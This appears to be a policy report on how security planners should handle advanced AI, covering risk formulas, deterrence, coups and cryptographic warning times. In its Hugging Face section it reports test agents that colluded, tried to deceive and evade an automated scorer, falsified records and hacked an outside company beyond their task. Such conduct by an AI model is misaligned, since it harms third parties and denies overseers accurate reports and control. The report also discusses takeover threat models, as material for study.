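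Even after the players learned that the attacker was an AI, they did not know its goals, how to communicate with it or which machines they could shut down. They fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical infrastructure sectors to decide what to protect. The designers wrote the AI as silent and already widespread, so the exercise cannot be used to estimate how likely such an attack is. It did reveal a gap in preparation, since the players said the United States had neither a plan for this crisis nor the means to carry one out.

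### The Hugging Face incident

A real incident in July 2026 raised some of the same problems. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

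Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed these events for the research groups METR and Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine.

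The apparent motive was to get a passing score. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way. The agents soon worked out how to produce the hidden codes without doing the tasks, but they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any code they had obtained improperly. They therefore looked for ways to deceive the scorer and searched Hugging Face for information about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack while recruitment was at its peak. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of the agents and judged it to be the main motive for about 60. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications closely.

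Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their assignment, and some questioned whether it was ethical. One refused to take part. Another carried on but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. Such restraint was rare, and more than 90 per cent of the agents using the message board when the attack began soon joined in.

If loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system, the incident as investigated does not qualify. Most of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on July 12, probably because of an outside process the investigators could not identify, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. The agents had a narrow goal, and the investigators did not find them trying to keep themselves running indefinitely. Their attempts to falsify their own records, which succeeded in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, were small tests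 aimed at the automated scorer, not at human investigators.

But OpenAI had lost track of what its own agents were doing. Its technical report dates the first unauthorised communication between agents to May. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* recounts that after Hugging Face announced on July 16 that AI agents had attacked it, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI was affected too. OpenAI realised only on July 20 that the attackers were its own agents. RAND's players had worried about this kind of delay. Their case was harder than the OpenAI incident, in which the responsible company was willing to cooperate and nobody was close to war.

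The investigation did not cover a later break-in by agents into OpenAI's own systems, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. The investigators could not rule out that it misled them.

Observers disagree about how alarming the incident is. Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Cotra thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company. The operation could then draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. A reader of the essay suggests a simpler explanation, that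 the agents were trying very hard to complete a task for which communication and concealment were useful.

The evidence on motive favours the simpler explanation. That explanation accounts less well for the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help others, although a researcher told the investigators that the agents had received some training in collaboration. For a security planner, the motive may matter less than it seems, because Hugging Face suffered the same intrusion either way. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing. IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling the incident a "warning shot" about possible loss of control.

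### Why punishment may not deter an AI system

A threat of punishment works only if the adversary values something the defender can take away. Governments have cities, armies and leaders to lose, and even a terrorist group usually has members and money. An uncontrolled AI system may have no territory and no fear of punishment. If it runs as many copies, destroying one may do it little harm, and a threat to destroy them all is credible only if the defender can find them all. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that by the time people discover that a system has been deceiving them, it could have copied itself widely and compromised the means of shutting it down.

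Several of the Hugging Face agents agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results would help the others. One still had a very large budget left and hesitated until other agents urged it to go ahead. It reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero", since it expected the scorer to disqualify it anyway. Threatening to shut down such an agent would probably have achieved little.

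The agents did respond to other risks. One abandoned an experiment after estimating that it had a greater than 10 per cent chance of ruining its own score. The agents also did not submit the codes they had worked out, which was the easiest way to cheat, because they expected the scorer to catch them. OpenAI was not running that check, and they would have passed. Their belief in the check was enough to deter them, which fits Jervis's point that deterrence depends on what the adversary believes. But it also led them to attack another company to learn how to get past the check, which was far more harmful than submitting the codes.

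Deterrence that works by making attacks fail is more likely to survive than deterrence by punishment, because it doesn't require the attacker to fear anything. Governments might also bargain with AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems with some legal freedoms might have less reason to deceive people or seize power, because they could pursue their goals openly, but acknowledge that those freedoms could also make a takeover easier. A government would need to know a system's goals to judge which effect was stronger, and RAND's players could not determine them.

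### Power grabs from within

RAND's five problems concern foreign rivals, individual attackers and AI systems that escape control. They do not include a president, general or company director who uses obedient AI to escape the law. Planners whose doctrine focuses on foreign enemies would also miss this danger, since the attacker may be the person who approves the threat assessment.

Laws limit rulers partly because rulers need other people. A leader who orders illegal arrests needs police officers to make them, clerks to process them and soldiers to put down protests. Any of them can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators depend on supporters who may abandon them. If AI systems and robots did this work and obeyed whoever commanded them, that check would disappear.

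People other than those in power could also stage such a coup. An employee of the company that builds a military's AI could insert secret instructions, or a foreign government could hack the system and take control of it. Hacking an automated army is especially attractive because the attacker can gain control of the weapons instead of only disabling them. A company at the technological frontier might also build an automated force from scratch, if robots could build more robots quickly enough.

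MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arrive before AI takeover. An AI acting alone would have to acquire money, allies and weapons, whereas an official or company director already has some of these and needs only a fairly capable AI assistant. A country could not rely on later, more capable AI to restore the balance, because the people who had seized power would control it. Their regime could also last, because human supporters grow old and change their minds, but a loyal AI model can be copied and reinstalled indefinitely.

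Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI being able to do most of the work of police, soldiers and officials, which today's systems can't. An AI that refuses unlawful orders is some protection against a coup, but it must sometimes disobey the people in charge of it. This conflicts with the aim of people worried about loss of control, who want those in charge to be able to correct or stop the AI. Deciding which orders an AI may refuse is therefore a constitutional question as much as a military one.

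Limits on power are easier to agree on before anyone knows who will hold it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that almost everyone in the United States might now agree that no individual or small group should be able to seize the government. Once it becomes clear who stands to gain, those people will have the motive and the means to block new limits. The same applies between countries. Two rivals with an uncertain chance of winning might each accept a guaranteed share of the benefits, but the winner would have little reason to offer one afterwards.

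### What a military frame leaves out

MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper covers far more than weapons and coups. They think that if companies keep scaling up AI, the world will probably go through a century's worth of technological progress in a decade, soon after AI matches human researchers. Societies would then have to make decisions in quick succession that they once had generations to make. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it changes the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. The table compares their list of grand challenges with RAND's five problems, although neither RAND nor Forethought made this comparison.

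| Grand challenge | Example | Closest RAND problem |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI behaves well in training and seizes control later | Artificial entities |
| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens or swarms of tiny drones | Wonder weapons and empowered non-experts |
| Concentration of power | A robot army that obeys one leader | Systemic shifts, but only between states |
| Value lock-in | A regime makes its ideology permanent | None |
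| AI agents and digital minds | Liability for AI agents, or rights for conscious AI | None |
| Space governance | One country claims most of the solar system's resources | Systemic shifts, in part |
| Competitive pressures | Countries cut safety work to keep up | Instability |
| Epistemic disruption | AI persuades people of falsehoods on a huge scale | None |
| Abundance | A few people keep most of the new wealth | None |
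| Unknown unknowns | Discoveries that nobody has imagined | None |

Some threats outside current doctrine would still affect security. If AI made it hard for ministers to tell good advice from manipulation, they would struggle with every other problem on the list. MacAskill and Moorhouse also see the opposite risk, that officials become so wary of persuasive AI that they ignore true and urgent warnings. Better AI tools for fact-checking and forecasting could help, but a defence ministry that deals only with enemy propaganda would probably not think to build them.

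Thinking in military terms can also hide what rivals stand to gain from cooperating, because planners tend to see a rival's gain as their own country's loss. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an intelligence explosion could create so much wealth that a country would gain more from a smaller share of a well-managed explosion than from winning a destructive race. A country could also lose its position without a war if a rival reached the resources of the solar system first. That rival could come to dominate everyone else without attacking them or even making them poorer.

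The breadth of Forethought's list is also a weakness. Nobody can measure whether a decision changes the value of the future by one part in a thousand. A security ministry responsible for wealth, ideology and machine consciousness would have no clear priorities, and it might acquire powers that make a coup easier. Some of these subjects belong with courts, parliaments and civilian regulators.

MacAskill and Moorhouse narrow the list by asking which problems can wait until more capable AI can help. Work can wait if later AI will do it far better and nothing irreversible happens first, but not if the danger arrives early, preparations take years, or the chance to agree on rules will soon pass. Human power grabs are a danger that arrives early. The chance to agree on space law will soon pass, because they expect major new agreements by around 2027, and the last significant treaty has stood almost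 unchanged for nearly sixty years.

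## Does the standard formula for security risk work against an adversary that outthinks the defender?

After a government decides which threats its security ministry should cover, it has to divide a budget among them. A common tool is the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula, which estimates risk by multiplying those three factors. Risk analysts were already arguing about the formula when the main worry was terrorism, because terrorists adapt to the defences they see. A highly capable AI system might adapt much better than any terrorist.

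### Factors that move together

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, examined how the US Department of Homeland Security used the formula to set priorities for protecting infrastructure. Cox found that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, and that planners cannot simply add up the risks it gives or use its scores to decide how best to spend a budget. Its inputs are also subjective and ambiguous.

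The correlation problem is easy to see with numbers. Suppose that the threat to a site and its vulnerability both vary from day to day, that each averages 0.5, and that a successful attack costs 100. Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 100, or 25. But if attackers come only when the guards are away, both factors might be 1 on half the days and 0 on the others. The true expected loss is then 50. If the guards are away only when no attacker is near, it is 0. In general:

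average of (threat × vulnerability) = average threat × average vulnerability + their covariance

The covariance measures how much the two factors rise and fall together. It is +0.25 in the first case and −0.25 in the second. An attacker who watches the site will choose days when the guards are away, so the formula tends to understate the risk from such attackers.

A careful analyst can correct this particular error. RAND's version of the formula uses the chance of damage *given* an attack. If attackers come only when the guards are away, that chance is 1, and 0.5 × 1 × 100 gives the right answer. But to make this correction, the analyst has to know how attackers choose their days.

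A separate problem is that adding up risks assessed one at a time can miss the harm from combined failures. If either of two power lines can supply a city alone, losing one does little harm, so an analyst who assesses each line separately will find little risk. But an attacker can black out the city by cutting both lines.

### Estimates that an attacker can use

Cox and Gerald Brown, an operations researcher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, later made the broader argument that an attacker can make the defender's estimates wrong by reading them (Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences, and the bottom two, expecting failure, and choose the one in the middle. The attacks the experts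 considered most likely would then never happen. A different attacker, unsure what would work, might copy whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed. The experts would then be right, but a random ranking would have been right too, because the attacker would have copied that instead.

Secrecy does not solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, an attack has a 30 per cent chance of success at port A and a 60 per cent chance at port B. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 at one port or to 200,000 at both. An attacker with no further information would choose B, so a conventional analysis favours defending only B.

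Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work. If it would, the attacker goes ahead. If not, the attacker tries A instead. The average number of lives saved is:

Defending B only: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000

Defending both: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

If the research could only move the odds for B to 40 or 80 per cent and those for A to 25 or 35 per cent, B would always be the better target, and defending only B would be correct. The right defence therefore depends on how much the attacker can learn. A government facing an AI system more capable than its own analysts would struggle to estimate this.

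Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invented the following history, in which the attackers know which of their members are well trained and the defender does not.

| Attackers | Successful attacks of type A | Successful attacks of type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

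The defender sees only the bottom row and strengthens the defences against A. Yet B works about twice as often for both groups. A succeeds more often overall only because elite attackers mostly chose it. If the new defences push attackers towards B, each group's success rate roughly doubles. The defender needs to know which group carried out each attack, and a longer record without that information would not help.

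### The case for estimating attack probabilities

Brown and Cox were answering *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which defended the use of attack probabilities. Like Kaplan and Garrick, Ezell and colleagues treat a probability as a statement of what an analyst knows. They argued that governments act on uncertain intelligence anyway, and that verbal estimates can hide disagreement that numbers would reveal. In 1951, for example, American intelligence officers called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officers, had odds of 65 to 35 in mind, while the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other officers, their estimates ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

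Ezell and colleagues accepted that terrorists adapt, and recommended estimating the probabilities under current defences and again after each change. Analysts often cannot tell whether terrorists have noticed a new defence, so Ezell and colleagues suggested giving leaders both sets of estimates. They also argued that experts can often compare risks they cannot measure. An expert may not know the odds of a nuclear attack in the next ten years but can still judge that a dirty bomb is easier to make than a nuclear device.

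In *Letter to the Editor*, Ezell and Collins (2011) responded to Brown and Cox's paper by arguing that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples do not prove that other methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that analysts cannot take into account knowledge they do not have, and that a single counterexample disproves a general claim.

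Brown and Cox's examples disprove the claim that the formula reliably gives useful priorities, but they do not show how often it misleads in practice or whether defenders would have spent a real budget better with another method. Ezell and colleagues' advice to re-estimate after each change works only if the defender has time to do so between attacks. Defenders may have months while terrorists plan their next attack, but AI agents could change their approach within minutes.

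The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) mostly supported the critics. The committee concluded that multiplying the three factors is "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism. It accepted that analysts could in principle account for correlations between the factors, but found it harder to account for feedback, in which a choice that affects one factor changes the others. The committee cited Cox's work, so its conclusion is not entirely independent evidence, but it also examined six of the department's methods. Using one of them, officials calculated that better security in part of Chicago would produce "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee could not tell what the figure meant, and noted that a 20 per cent error in the underlying scores could reverse the result.

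The committee thought much better of the department's models for earthquakes, floods and hurricanes, which use the same formula. Those models rely on extensive data, and researchers have checked them against real events. Natural hazards also do not adapt to get around defenses, as an adversary can.

### Planning for the attacker's best reply

Cox recommended replacing the formula with a two-level model, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and then chooses the defence for which that reply does the least damage.

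Suppose that site A is worth 100 and site B is worth 80. Analysts expect the next attack to hit A with a probability of 70 per cent and B with a probability of 30 per cent. Any attack succeeds, but each share of the budget removes the same share of a site's loss, so spending half the budget on A halves the loss there. If *x* is the share of the budget spent on A, the formula gives an expected loss of:

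0.7 × 100(1 − *x*) + 0.3 × 80*x* = 70 − 46*x*

This is lowest when *x* = 1, so the planner spends everything on A and predicts a loss of 24. An attacker who sees this allocation hits B and causes a loss of 80.

In a two-level model, the planner assumes that the attacker will hit whichever site has the larger remaining loss, 100(1 − *x*) or 80*x*. The worst case is smallest when the two are equal, at *x* = 100 ÷ 180, or about 0.56. The planner therefore splits the budget about 56 to 44, which limits the loss to about 44 at either site.

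The split budget does worse than spending everything on A if the attacker ignores the defences and the original probabilities are right. The loss is still 44 with the split, compared with 24 if everything goes to A. The split is better on average if the chance that the attacker looks at the defences first and adapts is above about 37 per cent.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) applied the method to a more realistic problem by adding a third level, in which the operator of a damaged system reroutes supplies to limit the harm. The test case was a standard model of an electricity grid with 69 power lines, where the defender could protect eight lines and the attacker could then strike four. Without any protection, the worst attack cost $915,023 an hour, including unmet demand. The best plan reduced the cost of the worst attack to $421,028 an hour, and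 it protected only two of the four lines hit in the original attack. A planner might naturally protect all four of those lines, but even with the best choice of four more, the cost fell only to $538,192.

The example also shows a weakness of ranked lists of critical assets. Planners who get more money usually move down the list, but the best set of nine assets may have nothing in common with the best set of eight. Brown and colleagues compare this to a town with one bomb-disposal truck, which belongs in the centre. With two trucks, the town would do better to put both somewhere else.

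The researchers assumed that the attacker understands the system perfectly and uses every resource to do as much damage as possible. They called these assumptions "strong but prudent" because an attacker who knows less can do no more harm than the model predicts. The assumptions don't solve the problem of an attacker who knows more than the defender.

Deception can help the defender, but perhaps not for long. In a model of the border near Yuma, Arizona, Brown and colleagues estimated that the existing defences had a 4 per cent chance of detecting an infiltrator who took the best route. Visible improvements raised this to 11 per cent. A hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks raised it to 60 per cent, although they expected infiltrators to discover these eventually. An AI system that could make thousands of attempts and share the results among its copies might discover them much sooner.

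### Attacks that nobody listed

A planner calculates the attacker's best reply by taking the worst outcome over a list of possible attacks. Adding attacks to the list can make that outcome worse but never better. If the attacker knows of attacks that are not on the list, 44 is a minimum for the worst case, though a planner could easily mistake it for the maximum.

Suppose the attacker in the earlier example finds a third site, C, worth 150, that nobody thought to protect. The loss is then 150. The attacker might also find a way around the new defences at A and cause a loss of 100. Better computers would not solve this problem, because they would calculate the best reply from the same incomplete list.

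The Hugging Face attack was this kind of surprise. To predict it with a two-level model, OpenAI would have had to include among its test agents' options breaking into an outside company to learn about the scoring.

Kaplan and Garrick's extra row for "everything else" does not solve this either. An analyst can assign the row a probability, but the row does not specify what an attack would hit, how it would work or which defences would reduce the damage, all of which a two-level model requires.

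Analysts have tried to make their lists more complete. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, start from the asset instead of from intelligence about particular enemies. They pair each important part of a site with each type of threat that could damage it. This method can identify attacks for which there is no intelligence, but only if they belong to a known type. Their sample table, which covers six parts and 11 types of threat, pairs a cyberattack with the computer network but not with the pipeline. An analyst would have to notice separately that an attacker could damage the pipeline *through* the network.

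The defender may also misunderstand what the attacker wants. Wang and Bier's *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences* allows for this by including goals that matter to the attacker but are unknown to the defender. The paper uses this method to divide a budget among ten American urban areas. The method can therefore account for an unexpected choice among those areas, but not for an attack on something else.

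The National Research Council recommended using red teams, groups that play the attacker and look for new methods of attack. But it warned that long lists of speculative attacks can disrupt planning, and it called the question of how to model new threats large and unsolved. A government could use its own AI as a red team. That should work best if its AI is about as capable as the attacker's, so states with less capable AI, which most need the help, might benefit least.

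The defender can also spend money on recovery, which can help whatever the cause of the damage. Brown and Cox recommend shifting attention from guessing where risk is highest to calculating which investments would make infrastructure most resilient. In the example with three sites, suppose spending the whole budget on repair crews and spare parts would reduce the loss at any site by 40 per cent. The worst loss at the listed sites would rise from about 44 to 60, but the loss at C would fall from 150 to 90. Which plan is better depends on how likely the attacker is to find C, and the defender cannot estimate the chance of an attack that nobody has thought of.

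### Missing history and extreme losses

Flood experts also have to estimate events that are missing from their records. A river may have only 50 to 100 years of measurements, far too few to show how often a thousand-year flood occurs. Researchers can extend the record with geological traces of older floods, but there is no comparable record of attacks by AI systems more capable than people.

Statistical forecasting can make this gap hard to notice. In their rejoinder, Brown and Cox cite an evaluation of a system that the US military research agency DARPA developed to predict international crises. Simple models came close to the system's targets of 80 per cent accuracy and 70 per cent precision, largely by assuming that whatever had happened before would continue. Such models can score well while missing every new conflict and every end to an existing one. A model that predicts no AI attack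 this year because there was none last year would have the same flaw.

The lack of history matters more when possible losses are very large, because the average loss can then depend almost entirely on events that have never happened. Suppose a catastrophe would cost €10 trillion. The expected loss is €100 million a year if the annual chance is 1 in 100,000, €1 billion if it is 1 in 10,000, and €10 billion if it is 1 in 1,000. Fifty years without the catastrophe would hardly help an analyst choose between these estimates, because the chance of such a quiet period is about 95 per cent at the highest estimate and more than 99.9 per cent at the lowest.

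This uncertainty affects the whole budget. The substation attack described earlier had an expected loss of €2 million a year, and thicker walls would save €1.2 million of it. If the catastrophe has a chance of 1 in 10,000, a programme that made it 1 per cent less likely would save €10 million a year on average. The programme would look far better than the walls, but nobody could measure whether it had achieved that 1 per cent. Officials could therefore justify almost any spending by claiming that it slightly reduces the chance of a huge loss.

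Some kinds of loss are so uneven that a few events dominate the average even when the probabilities are known. Suppose that the chance of a loss greater than *x* is *x*^(−α), for any *x* of at least 1. A smaller α makes extreme losses more common. For α above 1, the share of the average that comes from the worst 1 per cent of events is:

0.01^(1 − 1/α)

Those events account for 10 per cent of the average loss if α is 2, and about 66 per cent if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or below, the average is infinite. A real state cannot lose more than everything it has, so its average loss is finite, but the figure depends on where the analyst sets that limit. Nobody has enough data to estimate α for attacks by superintelligent systems, or to know whether the losses from such attacks would follow this pattern.

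An average is also a poor guide to losses that the state would not survive. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve shows such losses, but the analyst still has to guess their probabilities.

### What planners can keep

Planners can still compare two defences of the same asset without knowing the chance of attack. At the substation, thicker walls would cut the chance that a bombing succeeds by 15 percentage points. If cameras at the same price would cut it by only 5 points, the walls prevent three times as much expected damage. The chance of attack multiplies both results equally, so it cancels out. Planners do need it to decide whether the walls are worth their price, or whether the money would do more good at another site. The comparison assumes that the attacker will not change methods in response.

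Protecting known assets remains worthwhile because many ordinary criminals, terrorists and foreign agents will still use familiar methods. Even a more capable attacker may take the easiest route, and closing it forces the attacker to spend time and resources on another. A two-level model helps planners divide money among these assets if they treat its result as the worst attack they know about. The National Research Council recommended that the department continue to consider threat, vulnerability and consequences, while recognising how complex each is for terrorism. Planners can still use the three as a checklist in cases where multiplying them isn't useful.

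Layered protection also remains useful, but planners often rely on it too heavily. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of intruders and fail independently, only 0.1 per cent get past all three. Brown and colleagues multiply probabilities this way in their border model and state that they assume independence. A clever attacker looks for one weakness that defeats every layer, such as a shared password or faulty software used in all of them. If that weakness exists in 10 per cent of systems and the attacker can always find it, at least 10 per cent of systems are open to attack, however many layers share it. Layers that work in different ways, such as a software filter, a human check and a physical disconnection, are less likely to share a weakness.

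Planners should stop adding up these products to rank every danger on a single scale. A figure for burglary at a depot may be based on hundreds of cases and familiar methods of attack, while one for an attack by a superintelligent system would be based on an incomplete list of methods and a guess about the largest possible loss, with no past cases. Putting both in the same column would make them look equally reliable, and the guess could determine where most of the money goes.

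## Can defence programmes and intelligence warning keep pace?

A government that has chosen the right defence still has to build it before the threat arrives. Major weapons take a decade or more to build, so ministries order them based on forecasts of scientific progress and rely on intelligence warnings to correct those forecasts in time. Fast AI progress could make the forecasts less accurate and delay the warnings.

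### Two clocks

In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, describe defence planning as relying on two clocks that run in step. One marks how fast a country develops its own weapons and defences. The other marks the progress of science and technology, which determines what an adversary could build. While the clocks stay in step, a defence ministry can guess what its equipment will face over its working life. They argue that AI will push the clocks out of step because it speeds up science far more than it speeds up weapons programmes.

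Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine, which will carry American nuclear missiles, formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. The navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. If science moved at twice its usual pace, 22 years' worth of progress would happen during those 11 years of construction. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a century's progress in a decade likely, and at that pace the same 11 years would bring 110 years' worth.

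A navy can fit new sonar and computers to an old hull, but some upgrades take nearly as long as new weapons. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes ten years. Generous and colleagues also doubt that every weakness AI finds could be fixed. They would rather prepare many different ways to strike back, including some the United States developed but never deployed, since one discovery is unlikely to defeat them all. They admit this could start an arms race.

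AI might also shorten weapons programmes by speeding up design work and paperwork. It would do less to speed up welding, sea trials and budget votes, at least until robots work faster and legislators approve budgets more quickly.

### Forecasts built on AI's successes

Generous and colleagues imagine an analyst in 2010 or 2015 who makes forecasts by extending the trends of the time. They compare these forecasts with what AI had achieved by about 2023 to show how far scientific progress has already moved ahead of such projections.

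| Field | Earlier rate of progress | Time needed at that rate to match AI |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016 | Until the 2070s |
| Weather simulation | Computing speed doubled every 18 months | Until 2045, for a 45,000-fold speed-up |
| New materials | About 2,500 new stable compounds a year | More than a century, for nearly 400,000 compounds |

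The projected date for protein structure prediction depends on the assumed shape of the trend. A straight line gains about 0.8 percentage points a year and reaches 80 per cent accuracy around 2075. If accuracy instead grew by the same percentage each year, it would reach 80 per cent around 2040. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that solved most of the problem, reached that level in 2020, so the analyst would have been wrong by about 55 years with the first projection and 20 with the second.

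The weather figure is about 15.5 doublings, or 23 years of hardware improvement, and leaves out improvements in conventional software. Generous and colleagues treat weather as representative of the simulations behind modern weapons, but weather models can learn from decades of daily observations, while nuclear weapons designers have far fewer tests to learn from. The 400,000 compounds are materials that a model predicts would be stable. Chemists still have to make them, and engineers have to find one that improves a missile or a tank.

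A more basic problem is that Generous and colleagues picked three fields in which AI had succeeded. They call AI's effect on science uneven but do not count the fields where it made little difference, so planners cannot use their cases to estimate how fast science as a whole is speeding up.

The average rate of progress across scientific fields matters less to a defender than to an economist, because an adversary needs only one useful breakthrough, and that can happen even if the average field hardly changes. To take an invented example, if a submarine's safety depends on ten independent scientific assumptions, and each has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a given decade, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 per cent.

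Turning a discovery into a fielded weapon also takes time. A rival whose AI learned to pick out submarines from ocean noise would still need sensors across thousands of kilometres of sea, ships to maintain them and years of trials. The defender might notice, and could use the time to change its patrols or build decoys. But a rival who discovered how to break a code would need only a computer to use the discovery. The gap between the pace of AI discovery and the pace of defence programmes is therefore more dangerous in software than for submarines. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues wrote that they knew of no AI breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but that a country with one would keep it secret.

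### Thousands of cheap attempts

The Los Alamos paper also compares the costs of human and AI research without extending a trend. Six specialists at $20,000 a month each cost $1.44 million a year. A very efficient team might produce one promising idea a year for factorising large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects much of today's encryption. Generous and colleagues estimate that such a long-shot idea costs perhaps a million dollars. They estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new factorising algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars.

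At $300 per thousand, a million dollars buys more than three million AI ideas. The AI search would be the better choice even if each of its ideas were three million times less likely to work than the specialists' single idea. A country with plenty of chips and electricity might therefore outdo one with better mathematicians.

The comparison holds only if the attempts differ from one another and are easy to check. A thousand ideas from one model may all overlook the same possibilities, in which case the later ones add little. As for checking, a computer can quickly tell whether a factorising method works on a test number. Generous and colleagues argue that new ways of identifying undersea vehicles are also easy to check, but that is plausible only for a navy that already has good recordings to test them on.

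### What an agency would watch

The first signs of a sudden acceleration in AI would appear in company records, not in shipyards or on test ranges. The table is our own list of what an agency would want to know and how much of it an outsider could find out.

| Indicator | What outsiders can see | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Figures the company chooses to publish | Logs of who or what did each task, and under how much supervision |
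| Pace of capability gains | Test scores of released models | Scores of models still in training |
| Computing use | Chip purchases, buildings and power lines | The split between customers, experiments, training and AI researchers |
| Unreleased models | Leaks and surprising published results | What the models can do and who uses them |

A satellite photograph can show the size of a data centre, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or running a hundred thousand AI researchers. Even METR's staff, working inside Anthropic, could publish only part of what they learned. Companies have commercial reasons for secrecy, and they employ most of the people who could interpret the data. American intelligence agencies mainly look abroad and face legal limits on what they may collect at home.

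Faster progress also shortens the notice that any indicator gives. Suppose an alarm goes off when a rival is four years of ordinary progress away from a dangerous capability. If progress is already twice as fast as usual, the government has two years. If the pace also doubles every year from then on, it has about 15 months.

Agencies could set the alarm to go off earlier, but they would get more false alarms. Suppose the chance of a dangerous acceleration starting in any year is 5 per cent. If an alarm catches 90 per cent of real cases but also goes off in 20 per cent of quiet years, about four in five of its warnings would be false. Leaders can tolerate that error rate if they respond by testing backup systems, but not if they respond by mobilising an army.

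Generous and colleagues propose attempting the breakthroughs first as another source of warning. No theory predicts what 100,000 AI agents on a supercomputer could discover, so they think a government has to run the agents to find out. They want an "AI Factory for Defense Science" in the national laboratories, including Los Alamos, which would stand to gain from the money. They also guess, without offering evidence for the number, that adversaries are, or soon will be, producing and evaluating tens of thousands of military breakthroughs a week. The argument that governments should search for their own weaknesses does not depend on that number. Within about a year, two AI companies had done something similar with cryptography.

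### Short notice in cryptography

In June 2026 President Trump ordered American agencies to adopt post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026) that the order set deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for the rest. Those deadlines suited a threat that experts had seen coming for decades.

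Less than six months later, a different threat made officials want to go faster. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that while testing unreleased models "in recent months", their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and do not affect the new post-quantum standards. The companies had already told the US government, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates.

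On 2 December the NSA, the American code-making and code-breaking agency, and two other government offices responded by announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but called for rapid upgrades. The NSA also told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their migration immediately. A day later the standards agency NIST (2026) promised to retire old encryption on a faster timetable. Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027.

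Outsiders therefore had at most seven months between the public warning and the date by which two of the best-informed companies want to be safe. Officials had longer. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story based on two anonymous sources, reports that Anthropic paused its cryptography research in October and Google did so in November, both at the NSA's request. Any notice would have come too late for some secrets. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, and new encryption cannot protect the copies they already hold.

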